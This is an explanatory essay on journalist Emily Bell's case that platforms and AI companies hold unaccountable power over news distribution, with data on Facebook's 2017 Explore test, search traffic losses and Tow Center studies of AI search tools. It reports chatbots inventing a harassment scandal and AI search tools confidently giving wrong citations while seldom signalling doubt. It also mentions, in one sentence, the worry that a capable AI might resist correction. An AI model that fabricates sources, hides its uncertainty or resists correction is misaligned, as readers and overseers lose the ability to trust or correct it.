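# Emily Bell on the power of technology platforms and AI companies over news

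## Who Emily Bell is and what she argues

Emily Bell is a British journalist and academic who directs the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University's journalism school in New York. Before that she ran the Guardian's websites. Since a lecture at Oxford in 2014 she has argued that a handful of technology companies control how news reaches the public and answer to almost nobody for how they do it. She first made this argument about social networks and search engines, and since 2023 she has also applied it to the companies behind generative AI, software that produces text and images on request.

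Bell's argument concerns two kinds of company. Platforms, such as Facebook, Google and X, carry other people's material to the public and decide who sees what. AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and also Google, build large generative models and sell access to them.

### From the Observer to Columbia

Bell joined the Observer, a London Sunday paper, as a business reporter in 1990, and worked there and then at the Guardian for a total of twenty years. She set up the MediaGuardian website in 2000, became editor-in-chief of Guardian Unlimited, as the paper then called its site, in 2001, and took the new post of director of digital in September 2006, according to InPublishing's *Appointments to the Scott Trust*. When she left, the site drew 37 million unique visitors a month. Craig (2010), in Columbia's magazine, ranked it second only to the New York Times among the world's English-language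 newspaper sites.

Bell was optimistic about the internet in those years. The Guardian charged online readers nothing and let them post on its site, a large step for a company that had edited every word it published for over a century. Bell (2018) told the website UnHerd that publishers went without paywalls around 2000 because online advertising looked so healthy. On the podcast Best Case Scenarios in early 2026, she recalled the writers of the 1990s who had shown her generation the benefits of the new medium, and added, "Little did we know." When she criticises platforms, she is partly criticising a bet that she and her colleagues made.

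Columbia hired her in 2010 as the Tow Center's first director. In her first decade there, the centre ran more than 75 research projects, according to Columbia Journalism School's *Pioneering Digital Journalist and Professor Emily Bell Named Inaugural Leonard Tow Professor* (2020). She led two of the largest. One examined what Edward Snowden's leak of secret government documents meant for reporters and their sources. The other, "Platforms and Publishers", followed the dealings between news organisations and the companies that had come to dominate search and social media. The centre now also tracks publishers' contracts and lawsuits with AI companies, and the Columbia Journalism Review's *Who wins, who sues, who pays the price* covers an update to that record.

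In November 2025 Bell started a podcast, Journalism 2050, with Heather Chaplin, who directs the Journalism + Design Lab at the New School. They ask guests which past decisions might have changed the course of journalism, and what to do now. The first guest, the writer Douglas Rushkoff, picked the 1990s campaign to keep government off the internet. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Introducing the Journalism 2050 Podcast* (2025), Bell quotes him as saying that "if you get rid of government, you create a free space for corporations," a view close to the starting point of her own argument.

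### Her ties to the Guardian, and who pays for the research

Bell holds a post in the industry she writes about. In January 2013 she became a director of the Scott Trust, which owns the Guardian and exists to protect its independence. On 10 November 2021 she moved from the trust's board to the board of its operating company, Guardian Media Group (Scott Trust, *Corporate governance*, 2022). The move followed a review in which the trust decided that the company's board needed more people with direct experience of news (Scott Trust, 2021). She still described herself as a non-executive director in March 2026. Four other directors left between January and March of that year, but the company's filings in the British register of companies show no departure by Bell (Companies House, *Guardian Media Group PLC*).

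Bell's seat on the Guardian Media Group board involves her more closely in the business than her former seat on the Scott Trust did. The trust appoints the editor and looks after the endowment, while the board approves long-term strategy, appoints the chief executive and oversees large technology projects. Bell therefore helps oversee a publisher that has a licensing deal with OpenAI (a contract that lets an AI company use a publisher's work in return for money or services) and bargains with other AI companies. She disclosed the post when she wrote about a publishers' alliance that includes the Guardian, and it is also relevant to her other work on AI and news.

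Foundations pay for much of the Tow Center. The Tow Foundation gave $5 million for its launch, and the Knight Foundation, a large funder of American journalism, added $3 million in January 2015 (Benton, 2015, *Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gets $3m from Knight Foundation*). The MacArthur Foundation's page *Columbia University in the City of New York* lists four grants since 2016 that total $3.2 million. The first paid for research on news and social media, and artificial intelligence was added to the topics in 2018, well before ChatGPT. MacArthur was also the main funder of the platforms research that produced *The Platform Press* (Bell and Owen, 2017), which Knight, the Abrams Foundation and the Foundation to Promote Open Society also supported. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports the podcast, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Journalism 2050 Podcast*.

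MacArthur's description of its 2016 grant already refers to technology companies' "new role as part of the free press", so the funder accepted a good part of Bell's starting point before the research began. The centre also came to the question with a view, though that does not make its findings wrong. The Tow Center's *Our Funders* lists no platform or AI company among its donors. It does list the charity of Craig Newmark, who founded Craigslist, the free listings site that Bell mentions first when she explains how newspapers lost their small ads.

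### How newspapers paid for reporting

Before platforms, newspapers made money from readers, who bought the paper, and from advertisers, who paid to reach those readers. Bell said in the UnHerd interview that advertising brought in about 70 per cent of revenue at quality papers and readers about 30 per cent, with the proportions roughly reversed at tabloids. These are an editor's round numbers, not survey figures. On that split, a quality paper that lost half its advertising revenue would have to more than double its revenue from readers to make up the loss.

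Newspapers sold two kinds of advertising. Classified advertisements were small notices for jobs, houses and used cars. Local papers and the Guardian relied on them heavily, but Craigslist offered the same thing free. Display advertisements, which were larger and more designed, seemed safer for a while because Google was bad at them. Then readers moved to smartphones, and Google and Facebook learned to target advertisements at individuals by tracking their behaviour. Bell sees this change in the advertising model as the real break, more than anything the two companies did to the writing or delivery of news.

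Publishers also handled distribution, getting finished stories to readers through presses they owned, newsagents and home delivery. Bell told Best Case Scenarios that when she first worked in newsrooms, people saw what was going on in the world through journalism, and everything else was public relations that could not reach them unless somebody published it. One firm paid the reporter, delivered the story and sold the advertising space beside it, and the advertising profit covered the cost of the reporting. Online, platforms took over much of the delivery and advertising sales, while the reporting, which is the expensive part, stayed with the publishers.

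### The argument, reconstructed

Bell makes her case in lectures, columns and interviews, and its parts are scattered over more than a decade. Reconstructed as numbered premises, it runs like this:

1. A few private companies control how news reaches people.
2. They decide who sees what by opaque means, and they are unaccountable.
3. News organisations depend on them and cannot easily refuse their terms.
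4. Democracy needs independent reporting, which this market will not fund.

Therefore these companies need public rules and public duties.

Bell argues that a few technology companies control the distribution of news. Anybody can put a story online, but getting it in front of people is hard. In the 2016 Cambridge speech that became the Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook is eating the world* (2016), she said these companies hold a "far greater concentration of power" over distribution than ever before. The Columbia Journalism Review's *The Platform Press* (2017), which she co-wrote, extends the argument to money and describes how platforms "control what audiences see and who gets paid for their attention". As a result, she told the Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook "effectively decides which media outlets survive and which don't". By this account, a change in one company's software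 can close a newsroom in which that company has no stake.

Opacity and unaccountability are separate faults, though Bell usually names them together. A system is opaque when outsiders cannot see how it works. In 2016 she gave the example that if Facebook decided to favour video over text, publishers would find out only if the company told them or they noticed the effects. A company is unaccountable when it does not answer to voters, regulators or the people its decisions affect, and has no obligation to explain itself. Facebook could publish every line of its ranking software and still be unaccountable. Bell was referring to unaccountability when she warned against handing control to "a very small number of people, who are unelected and unaccountable". By 2018 she was calling Facebook's hold over publishers an "opaque dictatorship", because publishers had no due process and could not know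 what would change the next day.

Bell accepts that nobody elected newspaper owners either. Her 2016 speech describes some of the old gatekeepers as politically entrenched and occasionally corrupt, and in 2026 she called the model of the press baron, the single all-powerful proprietor, toxic. She argues that the number of gatekeepers and the rules around them have changed. Britain had safeguards to keep its media in many hands, and the United States relied on antitrust, the law against monopolies. She thinks neither has worked on companies whose services become more useful as more people join. She is therefore comparing several flawed powers under some restraint with a few much larger ones under very little, which is easier to defend than a claim that the press once had a golden age.

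A news organisation depends on a technology company when it needs the company's audience, money or tools so much that it struggles to refuse the company's terms. Publishers first depended on platforms for their audience. In 2018 Bell said that people used only five or six of their phone apps on a typical day and that news and weather apps made up about 3 per cent of use, so a publisher that tried to draw readers back to its own app was "playing a losing game". Newsrooms later came to depend on technology companies for tools as well. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Are Tech Companies Allies or Threats to Press Freedom?* (2026) she describes OpenAI, the AI search company Perplexity and the data-analysis firm Palantir as embedding themselves in newsrooms, and faults the newsrooms for a lack of foresight. A local paper with few subscribers would find it much harder to refuse a technology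 company's terms than the New York Times would. Bell expected the industry to split between publishers that could earn money from readers outside the platforms and those that would rely on the platforms' reach.

Bell's statement about democracy combines a value judgment with a forecast. She holds the value without qualification, telling Best Case Scenarios that "without journalism you cannot have a democracy." She also predicts that advertising and sales will not pay for enough reporting, but her evidence for this is mixed. In 2018 she said that local reporting "just isn't going to be profitable" in the new environment, and she wanted civic media outside the free market to replace it. But she is also encouraged by readers who voluntarily give money to the Guardian, and by New York Times subscribers whose puzzles and recipes help pay for its news. Her forecast is therefore best read as applying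 to local and other unglamorous reporting, which has no puzzles or recipes to help fund it.

This premise separates Bell's case from an ordinary complaint about market power. Without it, publishers would be like farmers who sell to a dominant supermarket, and competition law would be the natural way to settle the dispute. The conclusion depends just as much on the claims about platforms. If news were merely unprofitable and nobody controlled its distribution, the answer would be public subsidy, and technology companies would need no new duties.

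Even so, the conclusion depends on an unstated fifth premise, that governments will write such rules in the interest of a free press and not against it. In 2016 and 2018 Bell called for regulation with little hesitation. By January 2026 she no longer thought it realistic to expect help from the American regulatory system under an administration she describes as hostile to journalists.

### Power over information, control of AI, and publishers' money

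Bell is concerned with the people who control AI. This is easy to confuse with many AI researchers' worry that people will lose control of it, because a sufficiently capable system might pursue aims its makers never intended and resist correction. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026), Bell calls control over information technologies "an existential question for the world", a phrase those researchers might also use. Her example is a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused some of the Pentagon's demands over the use of its technology in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk". No AI system misbehaved; the company and the government disagreed over how AI may be used, and the public had no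 say. An AI system that obeyed its owners perfectly would not resolve Bell's worry, and might deepen it.

Bell's argument also overlaps with publishers' complaint that AI companies take journalism without paying for it. A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, told an industry congress in June 2026 that his profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" in the face of AI companies' abuses, as the Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger* reported. Bell agrees that original reporting deserves payment, and she has long wanted wealth to move from companies that exploit data to people who report on the effects. But in January 2026 she wrote that it was more important for journalists to demand that technology companies support the function of a free press and protect reporters under political pressure. Ten years earlier, she had called the fate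 of existing publishers "a much less important question" than what kind of information society people want.

If every AI company paid every publisher in full, the commercial grievance would be settled, but the same few companies would still decide what the public sees, by means nobody outside could inspect. Newsrooms that depended on their payments would also find it harder to report on them. Bell applies the same logic to the British publishers' alliance, which includes the Guardian. The alliance wants to recruit members around the world, and the Washington Post and CBS News would be obvious candidates on commercial grounds. Bell asks whether it should admit them, because their owners draw part of their wealth from the AI economy and, in her view, rely on good relations with the US government.

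## Social platforms and the loss of control over distribution

Bell made the case at length in the Reuters Memorial Lecture in Oxford on 21 November 2014. Alan Rusbridger, her former editor at the Guardian, was in the audience, along with people from Google, Twitter and Facebook (Lees 2014, *Silicon Valley and Journalism*). She told them that the press had lost control of the main routes by which stories reach readers, and that a small number of private companies in Silicon Valley now ran the public sphere. She did not think the trend could be reversed.

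Bell spent much of her lecture, published as *Silicon Valley and Journalism* (2015), arguing that technology companies are in the news business. She also described an earlier Oxford meeting between newspaper editors and technology founders, at which an executive from a search company lost patience with the editors. He told them that his industry had listened to users and advertisers and media companies had not, "and as a result you lost". Afterwards one editor consoled the others by saying that the technologists were not really in the news business.

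Greg Marra, the 26-year-old product manager of Facebook's News Feed (the stream of posts that users see when they open the site), told the New York Times that his team did not want to exercise editorial judgment over it. Bell replied that choosing people's news according to their social circle is already an editorial judgment. Facebook then had 1.3 billion users, and 30 per cent of American adults got news there. It kept its ranking formulae secret and could change them without notice. One news executive told Bell that Facebook had become the main way readers found his journalists' stories, and that knowing so little about how it sorted them "scares the hell out of me".

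Her main example was the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, that summer, after police shot Michael Brown, an unarmed young black man. The academic Zeynep Tufekci watched Twitter fill with reports while her Facebook feed had none until the next day. This was only one person's feed, and the stories did arrive, so the example is better evidence that Facebook's ranking could delay news than that it could bury it. Bell also cited two experiments by Facebook. One altered the feeds of 700,000 users for a week to see whether their moods would change. The other, in 2010, found that voting prompts raised turnout. Bell's point was that Facebook could have run thousands more without telling anyone, though neither experiment shows that it abused its position. She repeated a question from the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain about what would happen if Facebook sent the prompts only to one party's supporters.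 Unlike television stations, Facebook has no licence that a regulator can threaten.

In the same lecture, Bell also called Twitter perhaps the most useful tool for journalists since the telephone, and said the world was on the whole better because engineers had changed the language of news.

### The 2016 speech, step by step

The lecture described a loss of control. In her 2016 Cambridge speech, printed in the Columbia Journalism Review, Bell explained why publishers were about to give up more control voluntarily.

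Bell began with how people used their phones. They opened only a handful of apps a day and spent the largest share of that time on a social one. About 40 per cent of American adults considered Facebook a source of news, according to the Pew Research Center. Because only a few apps could attract regular use, companies fought to keep people inside their own. The longer a user stays, the more the company learns about that user and the more it can charge advertisers. A link to a newspaper's website sends the user away, so platforms had a reason to bring the newspaper's stories into their apps.

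Within about a year, Snapchat gave a few publishers their own channels, and Facebook launched Instant Articles, which opened publishers' stories inside the Facebook app instead of on their own sites. Apple and Google followed with Apple News and Accelerated Mobile Pages. Meanwhile, Apple let iPhone users install ad blockers, which removed ads from publishers' own pages but left most ads inside apps alone. Publishers that stayed off these platforms therefore risked losing the little money they made from phones. Bell added that publishers deserved the ad blockers because they had weighed down their pages with ads nobody wanted. Publishers that joined the platforms reported three or four times the traffic they would have expected. One told Bell it would probably be better off even if it handed Facebook everything.

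This was a sensible choice for a single publisher, but Bell worried that a publisher that delegated its technology and advertising sales to a platform would lose control of its revenue and its relationship with readers. The main way out of that dependence was to live on subscriptions or memberships, but those need readers who feel some attachment to a title, and that attachment is harder to build when its stories appear in somebody else's app. This is why she warned about unelected and unaccountable power and called for regulation.

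Bell conceded that the platforms had built something publishers could not have built even if they had wanted to. She called it "very good news" that companies with so much money were designing ways to distribute journalism, and she saw "huge benefits" in energetic founders such as Mark Zuckerberg taking over from the old gatekeepers.

### Six countries, October 2017

On 19 October 2017, Facebook began testing a split News Feed in Sri Lanka, Bolivia, Slovakia, Serbia, Guatemala and Cambodia. Global Voices' *Facebook's 'Explore Feed' Experiment Is Hurting Small Businesses, NGOs, and Political Groups* (2017) described the test from Cambodia. Advertisements and posts from friends stayed in the main feed. Posts from Pages, the accounts that newspapers, charities and political parties use, moved to a second feed, Explore, which users had to click to open. This applied even to Pages that a user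 followed. A publisher could return to the main feed by buying an advertisement.

Editors in Guatemala and Cambodia gave their early losses to Nieman Lab's *When a Facebook test moves news stories to a separate feed* (2017). Filip Struhárik, who ran social media at the Slovak newspaper Denník N, later published figures for his own paper, which appear in Pixel Envy's *On the Receiving End of Being De-Prioritized in Facebook's News Feed*. The outlets measured different things:

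| Outlet | Usual share of traffic from Facebook | Change after the test began |
|---|---|---|
| Soy502, Guatemala | 60–70% | Traffic down 66% |
| Nómada, Guatemala | Just under 50% | Traffic down 57% |
| Plaza Pública, Guatemala | Not stated | Visits from Facebook down 48% |
| Khmerload, Cambodia | Not stated | Reach of Facebook posts halved |
| Denník N, Slovakia | About 40% | Traffic down 3% in November and nearly 6% in December, year on year |

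If Facebook supplied just under half of Nómada's traffic, losing all its Facebook visits could not cut the total by 57 per cent. Either the figure covers only visits from Facebook, or the September days that Nómada used for comparison were unusually busy. The second explanation is quite possible, since Plaza Pública's director said that political turmoil had pushed up readership in the preceding weeks.

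Bell told UnHerd in 2018 that editors in the six markets had noticed a 60 per cent loss of traffic. That is about right for the worst-hit Guatemalan sites but far too high for Denník N. She also described all six countries as fragile democracies without much of an established press, which is a poor description of Slovakia. Facebook reach and interactions dropped at Sme, one of the country's main dailies, but Terenzani (2017) reported in *Slovak publishers now know better than to panic about Facebook Explore* that the biggest outlets' audiences held up. According to Struhárik, smaller Slovak sites did much worse, and some lost tens of percentage points.

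The lack of notice shocked Bell most. She said Facebook "didn't warn any of the news outlets", which was a slight overstatement. Facebook had told Soy502, one of its partners in the region, though the site was still unprepared for the scale of the drop. Khmerload's chief executive learned of the test from press coverage two days after it started, and Plaza Pública's director found out from a statement that Facebook published once the complaints had begun.

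The test affected politics in Serbia. Stevan Dojčinović edits KRIK, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates crime and corruption there. In an article excerpted in the Benton Institute's *Hey, Mark Zuckerberg*, he wrote that Facebook had let KRIK bypass mainstream channels. He told On the Media's *Facebook Mutes the News* that before the test KRIK paid Facebook to find new readers, but that during the test it paid to reach people who already followed its page and had to compete with richer outlets controlled by officials or organised crime figures.

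Facebook ended the test in March 2018. Mosseri (2018), who then ran the News Feed, explained in *Ending the Explore Feed Test* that users disliked having two feeds. He acknowledged feedback that the test had made important information harder to reach and that the company had explained the test poorly. He also confirmed that the single feed would now carry less from the media anyway, under a change Zuckerberg had announced in January.

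The test was part of the background to the "opaque dictatorship" that Bell described in 2018, which she allowed was sometimes benign. She also asked whether Facebook should be allowed to become the United Fruit of the 21st century, a reference to the American banana company that once dominated Guatemala. The comparison with dictatorship fits the secrecy and the absence of any appeal, but it fits less well in that a publisher can leave Facebook, and Sme could evidently have managed without it. KRIK's only alternative, however, was a media market in which its own government used advertising money to reward loyal outlets.

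### What became of her forecasts

In 2016 Bell expected that posting journalism directly to Facebook or other platforms would "become the rule rather than the exception", and thought publishers might even abandon their websites. But by April 2017 the Guardian, whose owner's board then included Bell, had stopped publishing in both Instant Articles and Apple News because it wanted readers on its own site, where it could build up membership and contributions (Fortune, 2017).

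Facebook then lost interest in news. In July 2022 its parent company, Meta, began telling American publishers that it would stop paying for stories in its News Tab, the app's section for journalism, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2022). Three months later it announced the end of Instant Articles, which it closed in 2023. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *Meta is killing off its Instant Articles format for news stories* said that posts with links to news articles made up less than 3 per cent of what people saw in the feed, and that it made no sense to over-invest in things users did not want. Axios' *Social media traffic to top news sites craters* (2023) found that traffic from Facebook and X to the top news sites had collapsed within a year. By May 2024 Facebook was sending publishers half as many visitors as a year earlier, according to Tobitt at the trade site Press Gazette. Meta also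 blocked news altogether in Canada.

Publishers kept their websites. Chartbeat measures traffic for publishers, and its *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) attributes about 41 per cent of page views on news sites to readers arriving from another page of the same site. Weekly page views across the publishers it tracks fell by only 6 per cent between 2024 and 2025, a drop that Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) calls normal. Bell was therefore wrong about written articles, but she was closer to right about video. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) finds that growth in online news video is overwhelmingly on outside platforms, while the share of people who watch it on publishers' own sites and apps has dropped to 23 per cent. The survey cannot separate publishers' videos on those platforms from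 everyone else's.

Facebook's retreat refutes Bell's prediction that the distinction between platforms and publishers would "melt completely". It does much less to undermine her claim about power, since publishers had no more say in the withdrawal than in the original invitation. She had also anticipated the retreat, saying in CJR's *The Facebook Armageddon* (2018) that her biggest fear was that Facebook would "give up" and decide that journalism was not part of its core vision.

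Bell's argument risks being unfalsifiable, because Facebook carrying the news and Facebook dropping it could both be taken as evidence of its power. But it would count against her if publishers lost Facebook's traffic and hardly noticed. Sme and Denník N came close to that, though Soy502 did not. Meta's own figure also supports her argument, even allowing for the five years between the numbers, because a type of post that was marginal to Facebook had supplied around two-thirds of one national news site's visitors.

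In January 2025 Meta reversed course again and said it would show more political content to people who wanted it. By March, Tobitt reported, Facebook's share of traffic from social media had grown at about three-quarters of the world's biggest news sites. Page views at the American site Salon more than doubled in three months. None of the executives in Digiday's *Some news publishers see resurgence of Facebook referral traffic* was counting on the growth to last.

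### How much publishers did to themselves

Many of Bell's critics think she is too easy on her own industry. Dave Winer, a software developer and blogging pioneer, wrote in reply to the 2014 lecture that he had warned journalists many times not to let the technology industry own their distribution, and that they let it happen "without any resistance whatsoever". WAN-IFRA, the international association of news publishers, reproduced his reply.

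Public Knowledge, an American group that campaigns on communications policy, has made the fullest case against blaming the platforms for the news industry's decline. It argues that media owners bought up newspapers and broadcasters, took on heavy debt and cut reporters well before Google and Facebook earned much from advertising, and that public trust was already falling. Newspapers began with a large advantage in attracting readers online, it says, but their owners squandered it over fifteen years as classified advertising disappeared. On this account, the platforms' later success does not show that they caused the decline. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor in New York, was blunter about the lost advertising, telling CJR, "It wasn't our money, it was our customers' money". The article disclosed that Facebook was a donor to his News Integrity Initiative.

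Bell accepts most of the critics' account of the history. In 2014 she said that news companies had lacked the technical literacy to see what was coming and the will to move fast enough, and that their old revenues had held them back. Four years later she described a lot of "foot-dragging" over the move online. She disagrees with the critics about the later damage. She said Google and Facebook had taken 90 per cent of the growth in the market, and local papers started to close. BuzzFeed and Vox were also in trouble, though they had started online and had no classified advertising to lose. She attributed this to a business model that could not survive without the patronage of a company like Facebook.

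This answers the point about classifieds well, but the point about choices less well. BuzzFeed chose to build on Facebook, while the New York Times and the Guardian put more effort into readers who would pay them directly, and Bell thought the two newspapers were coping better. Audrey Cooper, then editor of the San Francisco Chronicle, doubted that the press had much choice. She told On the Media that when people said the press should not have relied on Facebook, she asked whether the alternative was to ignore the place where everybody else was reading news.

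The objection mainly concerns who owes publishers money and has little bearing on the claim about control. Public Knowledge agrees that a handful of companies have outsized influence over how people communicate. It wants the law to require transparency and due process from them, both of which Bell found missing in the six-country test.

### Where people get news in 2026

The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets found that 54 per cent used social media and video networks for news, compared with 52 per cent for television and 51 per cent for news organisations' own websites and apps. It was the first time platforms had led, although their share was slightly lower than in 2021. According to Press Gazette, platforms were then at 56 per cent, television at 64 and news sites at 63. People have left the older sources without moving to platforms in similar numbers,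 and interest in news fell by 13 percentage points over the same period. Bell's account of platforms capturing the audience explains only part of the decline of the older sources.

Reliance on platforms has nevertheless grown. Thirty per cent of respondents now call social media and video networks their main source of news, up from 22 per cent five years ago, and 12 per cent use nothing else, twice the share in 2020. Much of the news they see there still comes from established news organisations. In the United States, a majority of adults use social media for news, and no other source reaches a majority, according to Aspen Digital's *Platforms, Publishers & the Future of News* (2026). In Japan, South Korea and some European countries, publishers' own sites remain ahead.

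Ownership of the major platforms is concentrated. Meta owns Facebook, where 43 per cent of respondents get news, and Instagram, where 26 per cent do. Google owns YouTube, which reaches 34 per cent with news, while TikTok reaches 20 per cent. Facebook's share had fallen for years before it rose in 2026, mostly among people aged 45 and over, and the Reuters Institute thinks Meta's decision to show more news is a likely reason. AI chatbots are still a much smaller source, but 10 per cent of respondents now use them for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier.

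## How the argument was extended to AI companies

Bell first applied her argument to AI companies in a Guardian column in March 2023, about three months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. She drew parallels with social media, arguing that the same kinds of investors were backing the new technology, that enthusiasm was again drowning out more cautious voices, and that the product had again reached the public before there were any rules for it. She expected false stories to spread on a larger scale this time, because social networks had spread stories that people wrote, while a chatbot could also write them, in huge quantities. She warned of a "fake news frenzy", a phrase that CJR's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (2023) repeated a month later.

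Bell infers this from a single precedent. The similarities she listed give fair reason to expect AI companies to release products quickly and deal with the harm afterwards, as social networks did. They are a weaker guide to what will happen to newspapers, because AI companies use news stories quite differently from social networks. Her point about rules was also slightly too strong, since by mid-April Italy had banned ChatGPT, at least temporarily, over alleged privacy violations.

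Bell wrote in the column that the models had no commitment to the truth, and there was plenty of evidence for this in 2023. ChatGPT, for example, had invented a sexual harassment scandal about the American law professor Jonathan Turley and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Her description fits today's chatbots less well, because they are far more capable and can search the web for recent news, but they still invent things.

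The rest of the column is about power, specifically who owns the models and whom the owners answer to. Better models don't weaken this part of the argument and may strengthen it, because a reader who gets an accurate AI answer has less reason to open the newspaper's own page.

### Answers in place of links

Bell's claim about control over distribution extends easily to AI companies, since Google is both a platform and an AI company. It now places AI Overviews, short summaries written by its models, above many of its search results. But while Facebook showed a newspaper's story under the newspaper's name and usually sent some readers back to its site, an AI company takes in the reporting along with everyone else's and writes an answer that can make the visit unnecessary.

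Pete Brown and Klaudia Jaźwińska studied this change in the Tow Center's *Journalism Zero* (2025). Between May and October 2024 they interviewed 34 people in the United States and Europe: 24 who worked in news, six former platform executives, two people from AI companies and two AI experts. All spoke anonymously, and the report does not claim that the sample represents the industry. One news executive compared the audiences that publishers had built on social platforms to improvements on a rented property, and said "the landlord evicted us". The report's title refers to a point at which journalism's ties to its audiences are completely cut, which Brown and Jaźwińska present as a threat, not as something that has already happened.

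They also say that AI companies need news more than social media companies do. When Meta blocked news in Australia in 2021, its policy chief, Nick Clegg, could say that the company neither took nor asked for the content it was supposed to pay for. AI companies cannot say this, because they train their models on published text and need fresh reporting to answer questions about current events. According to Brown and Jaźwińska, technology companies used to argue that they didn't need news, and now argue that they don't need to ask or pay for it. AI companies' need for news gives publishers some bargaining power if they can find a way to withhold it.

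Meanwhile, publishers are losing visits from Google. Axios reported that page views from Google Search fell 34 per cent between December 2024 and December 2025 across the sites that Chartbeat tracks, while chatbots supplied less than 1 per cent of publishers' page views. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that the 280 media leaders surveyed expected to lose 43 per cent of their search traffic over three years. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives a later Chartbeat figure, which shows a drop nearly as large in the single year to July 2026. Ziff Davis, the American owner of CNET and PCMag, lost 37 per cent of its Google referrals, as *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026) reports. AI Overviews showed its material 2.7 billion times, ten times the number of clicks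 it received.

None of these figures measures how much of the loss AI answers caused. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21 per cent of its staff. But that period begins before ChatGPT existed. A Pew Research Center study of 68,000 Google searches by 900 Americans, which Abu-Fadel also describes, provides more direct evidence. It found that people clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview just 1 per cent of the time.

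Total page views on the sites Chartbeat tracks barely fell, so readers have found other routes to the news. But small sites, with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, lost 60 per cent of their search traffic over two years, while large ones, with more than 100,000, lost 22 per cent, Search Engine Land reported. Bell's claim about distribution therefore holds best for the kind of local outlet she already thought the market would not fund.

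### Who answers for an AI answer

On 7 April 2026 Bell spoke at a Columbia University event on AI and the future of information, alongside Hillary Clinton and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's title was a question about whether the information environment was collapsing. Bell thought they were instead seeing "the realization of a completely different information ecosystem", one that does not favour people who want democracy to thrive. She objected to five companies being able to "shut off or elevate whatever they want without any accountability" (Columbia Journalism School, 2026).

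When a platform ranks stories, it can shut some off and elevate others. An AI company can also get a story wrong in its own product's words and attribute the mistake to a newspaper. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by CJR in March 2025, Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar, her colleague at the Tow Center, measured how often this happened. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, pasted a passage from each article into eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

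The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60 per cent of the queries. Perplexity did best, with 37 per cent wrong, and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, did worst, with 94 per cent. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but signalled doubt only 15 times, and it never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers and more wrong answers than the free ones, because they were less likely to decline.

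The researchers had chosen passages that an ordinary Google search traced to the original within the first three results. This guaranteed that Google would pass, so the test cannot show how much worse the AI tools were than a search engine on news in general. They ran each query only once, and few people look for news by pasting in a passage. The products they tested in February 2025 are long out of date, so the error rates should not be read as current.

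More important for Bell's argument, Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 passages from publishers that had blocked its crawler, the program that collects web pages. Publishers can tell crawlers to stay away using a file called robots.txt. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar acknowledge that Perplexity Pro may have found some of the text elsewhere, but blocking the crawler had not kept the publishers' work out of its answers.

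In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), the same two researchers examined a different kind of failure. Hours after American forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture, and it replied that this had not happened. Wired blamed the model's training data, which ended in September 2024. When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska concluded that the system had failed to search the first time. Searches take time and computing power, so the software runs them only for some questions, and AI companies do not disclose how it selects them.

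Two queries at different times are not enough to establish the cause, but this closely parallels Facebook's secret ranking formula. A hidden rule determines whether a reader gets today's news or an out-of-date answer, and outsiders have to guess the rule from the results. The authors call the failure a product defect because the companies advertise live search as a feature.

Many people use these tools knowing that they make mistakes. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar report in CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) that researchers at Northwestern University interviewed 20 people, all of whom preferred getting information from AI to going directly to a news publisher. Some saw CNN among the citations and trusted the answer without opening the link. A separate study of 53 people found a similar preference for chatbots, though participants used them to supplement reporting, not replace it. Both samples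 are small, but participants complained about the advertisements and paywalls on publishers' sites, so some of the readers who prefer AI answers are avoiding pages that publishers themselves made unpleasant. Bell had made much the same criticism when she said publishers deserved ad blockers.

### AI tools inside newsrooms

Bell's argument about dependence goes furthest beyond her earlier case. In a January 2026 Columbia Journalism Review article, she wrote that AI companies were embedding themselves in newsrooms and shaping journalism and its audiences to suit their own objectives. Facebook could influence what editors commissioned by sending traffic to some stories and not others, but a company whose software searches a reporter's documents or drafts a headline is involved before the story is ready to distribute.

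Bell cited as evidence a partnership between Fox News and Palantir, and an AI academy in India run by the Google News Initiative. She also listed the New York Times's lawsuit against Perplexity, which is better evidence of resistance. Her examples show technology companies gaining a place in newsrooms, but not that their tools have changed what anybody reports. Almost all of Brown and Jaźwińska's interviewees in 2024 said they were extremely cautious about moving their AI experiments into regular use. Newsrooms may have become less cautious by the time Bell wrote, but she gave no figures for how widely they used AI tools.

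The concern predates her article. In March 2024 the Tow Center published a report by Felix Simon, based on interviews with 134 news workers at 35 organisations in the United States, Britain and Germany, and with 36 outside experts. Columbia Journalism School's *Artificial Intelligence in the News* (2024) introduces the report by complaining that the industry's dependence on technology companies for AI had received too little attention.

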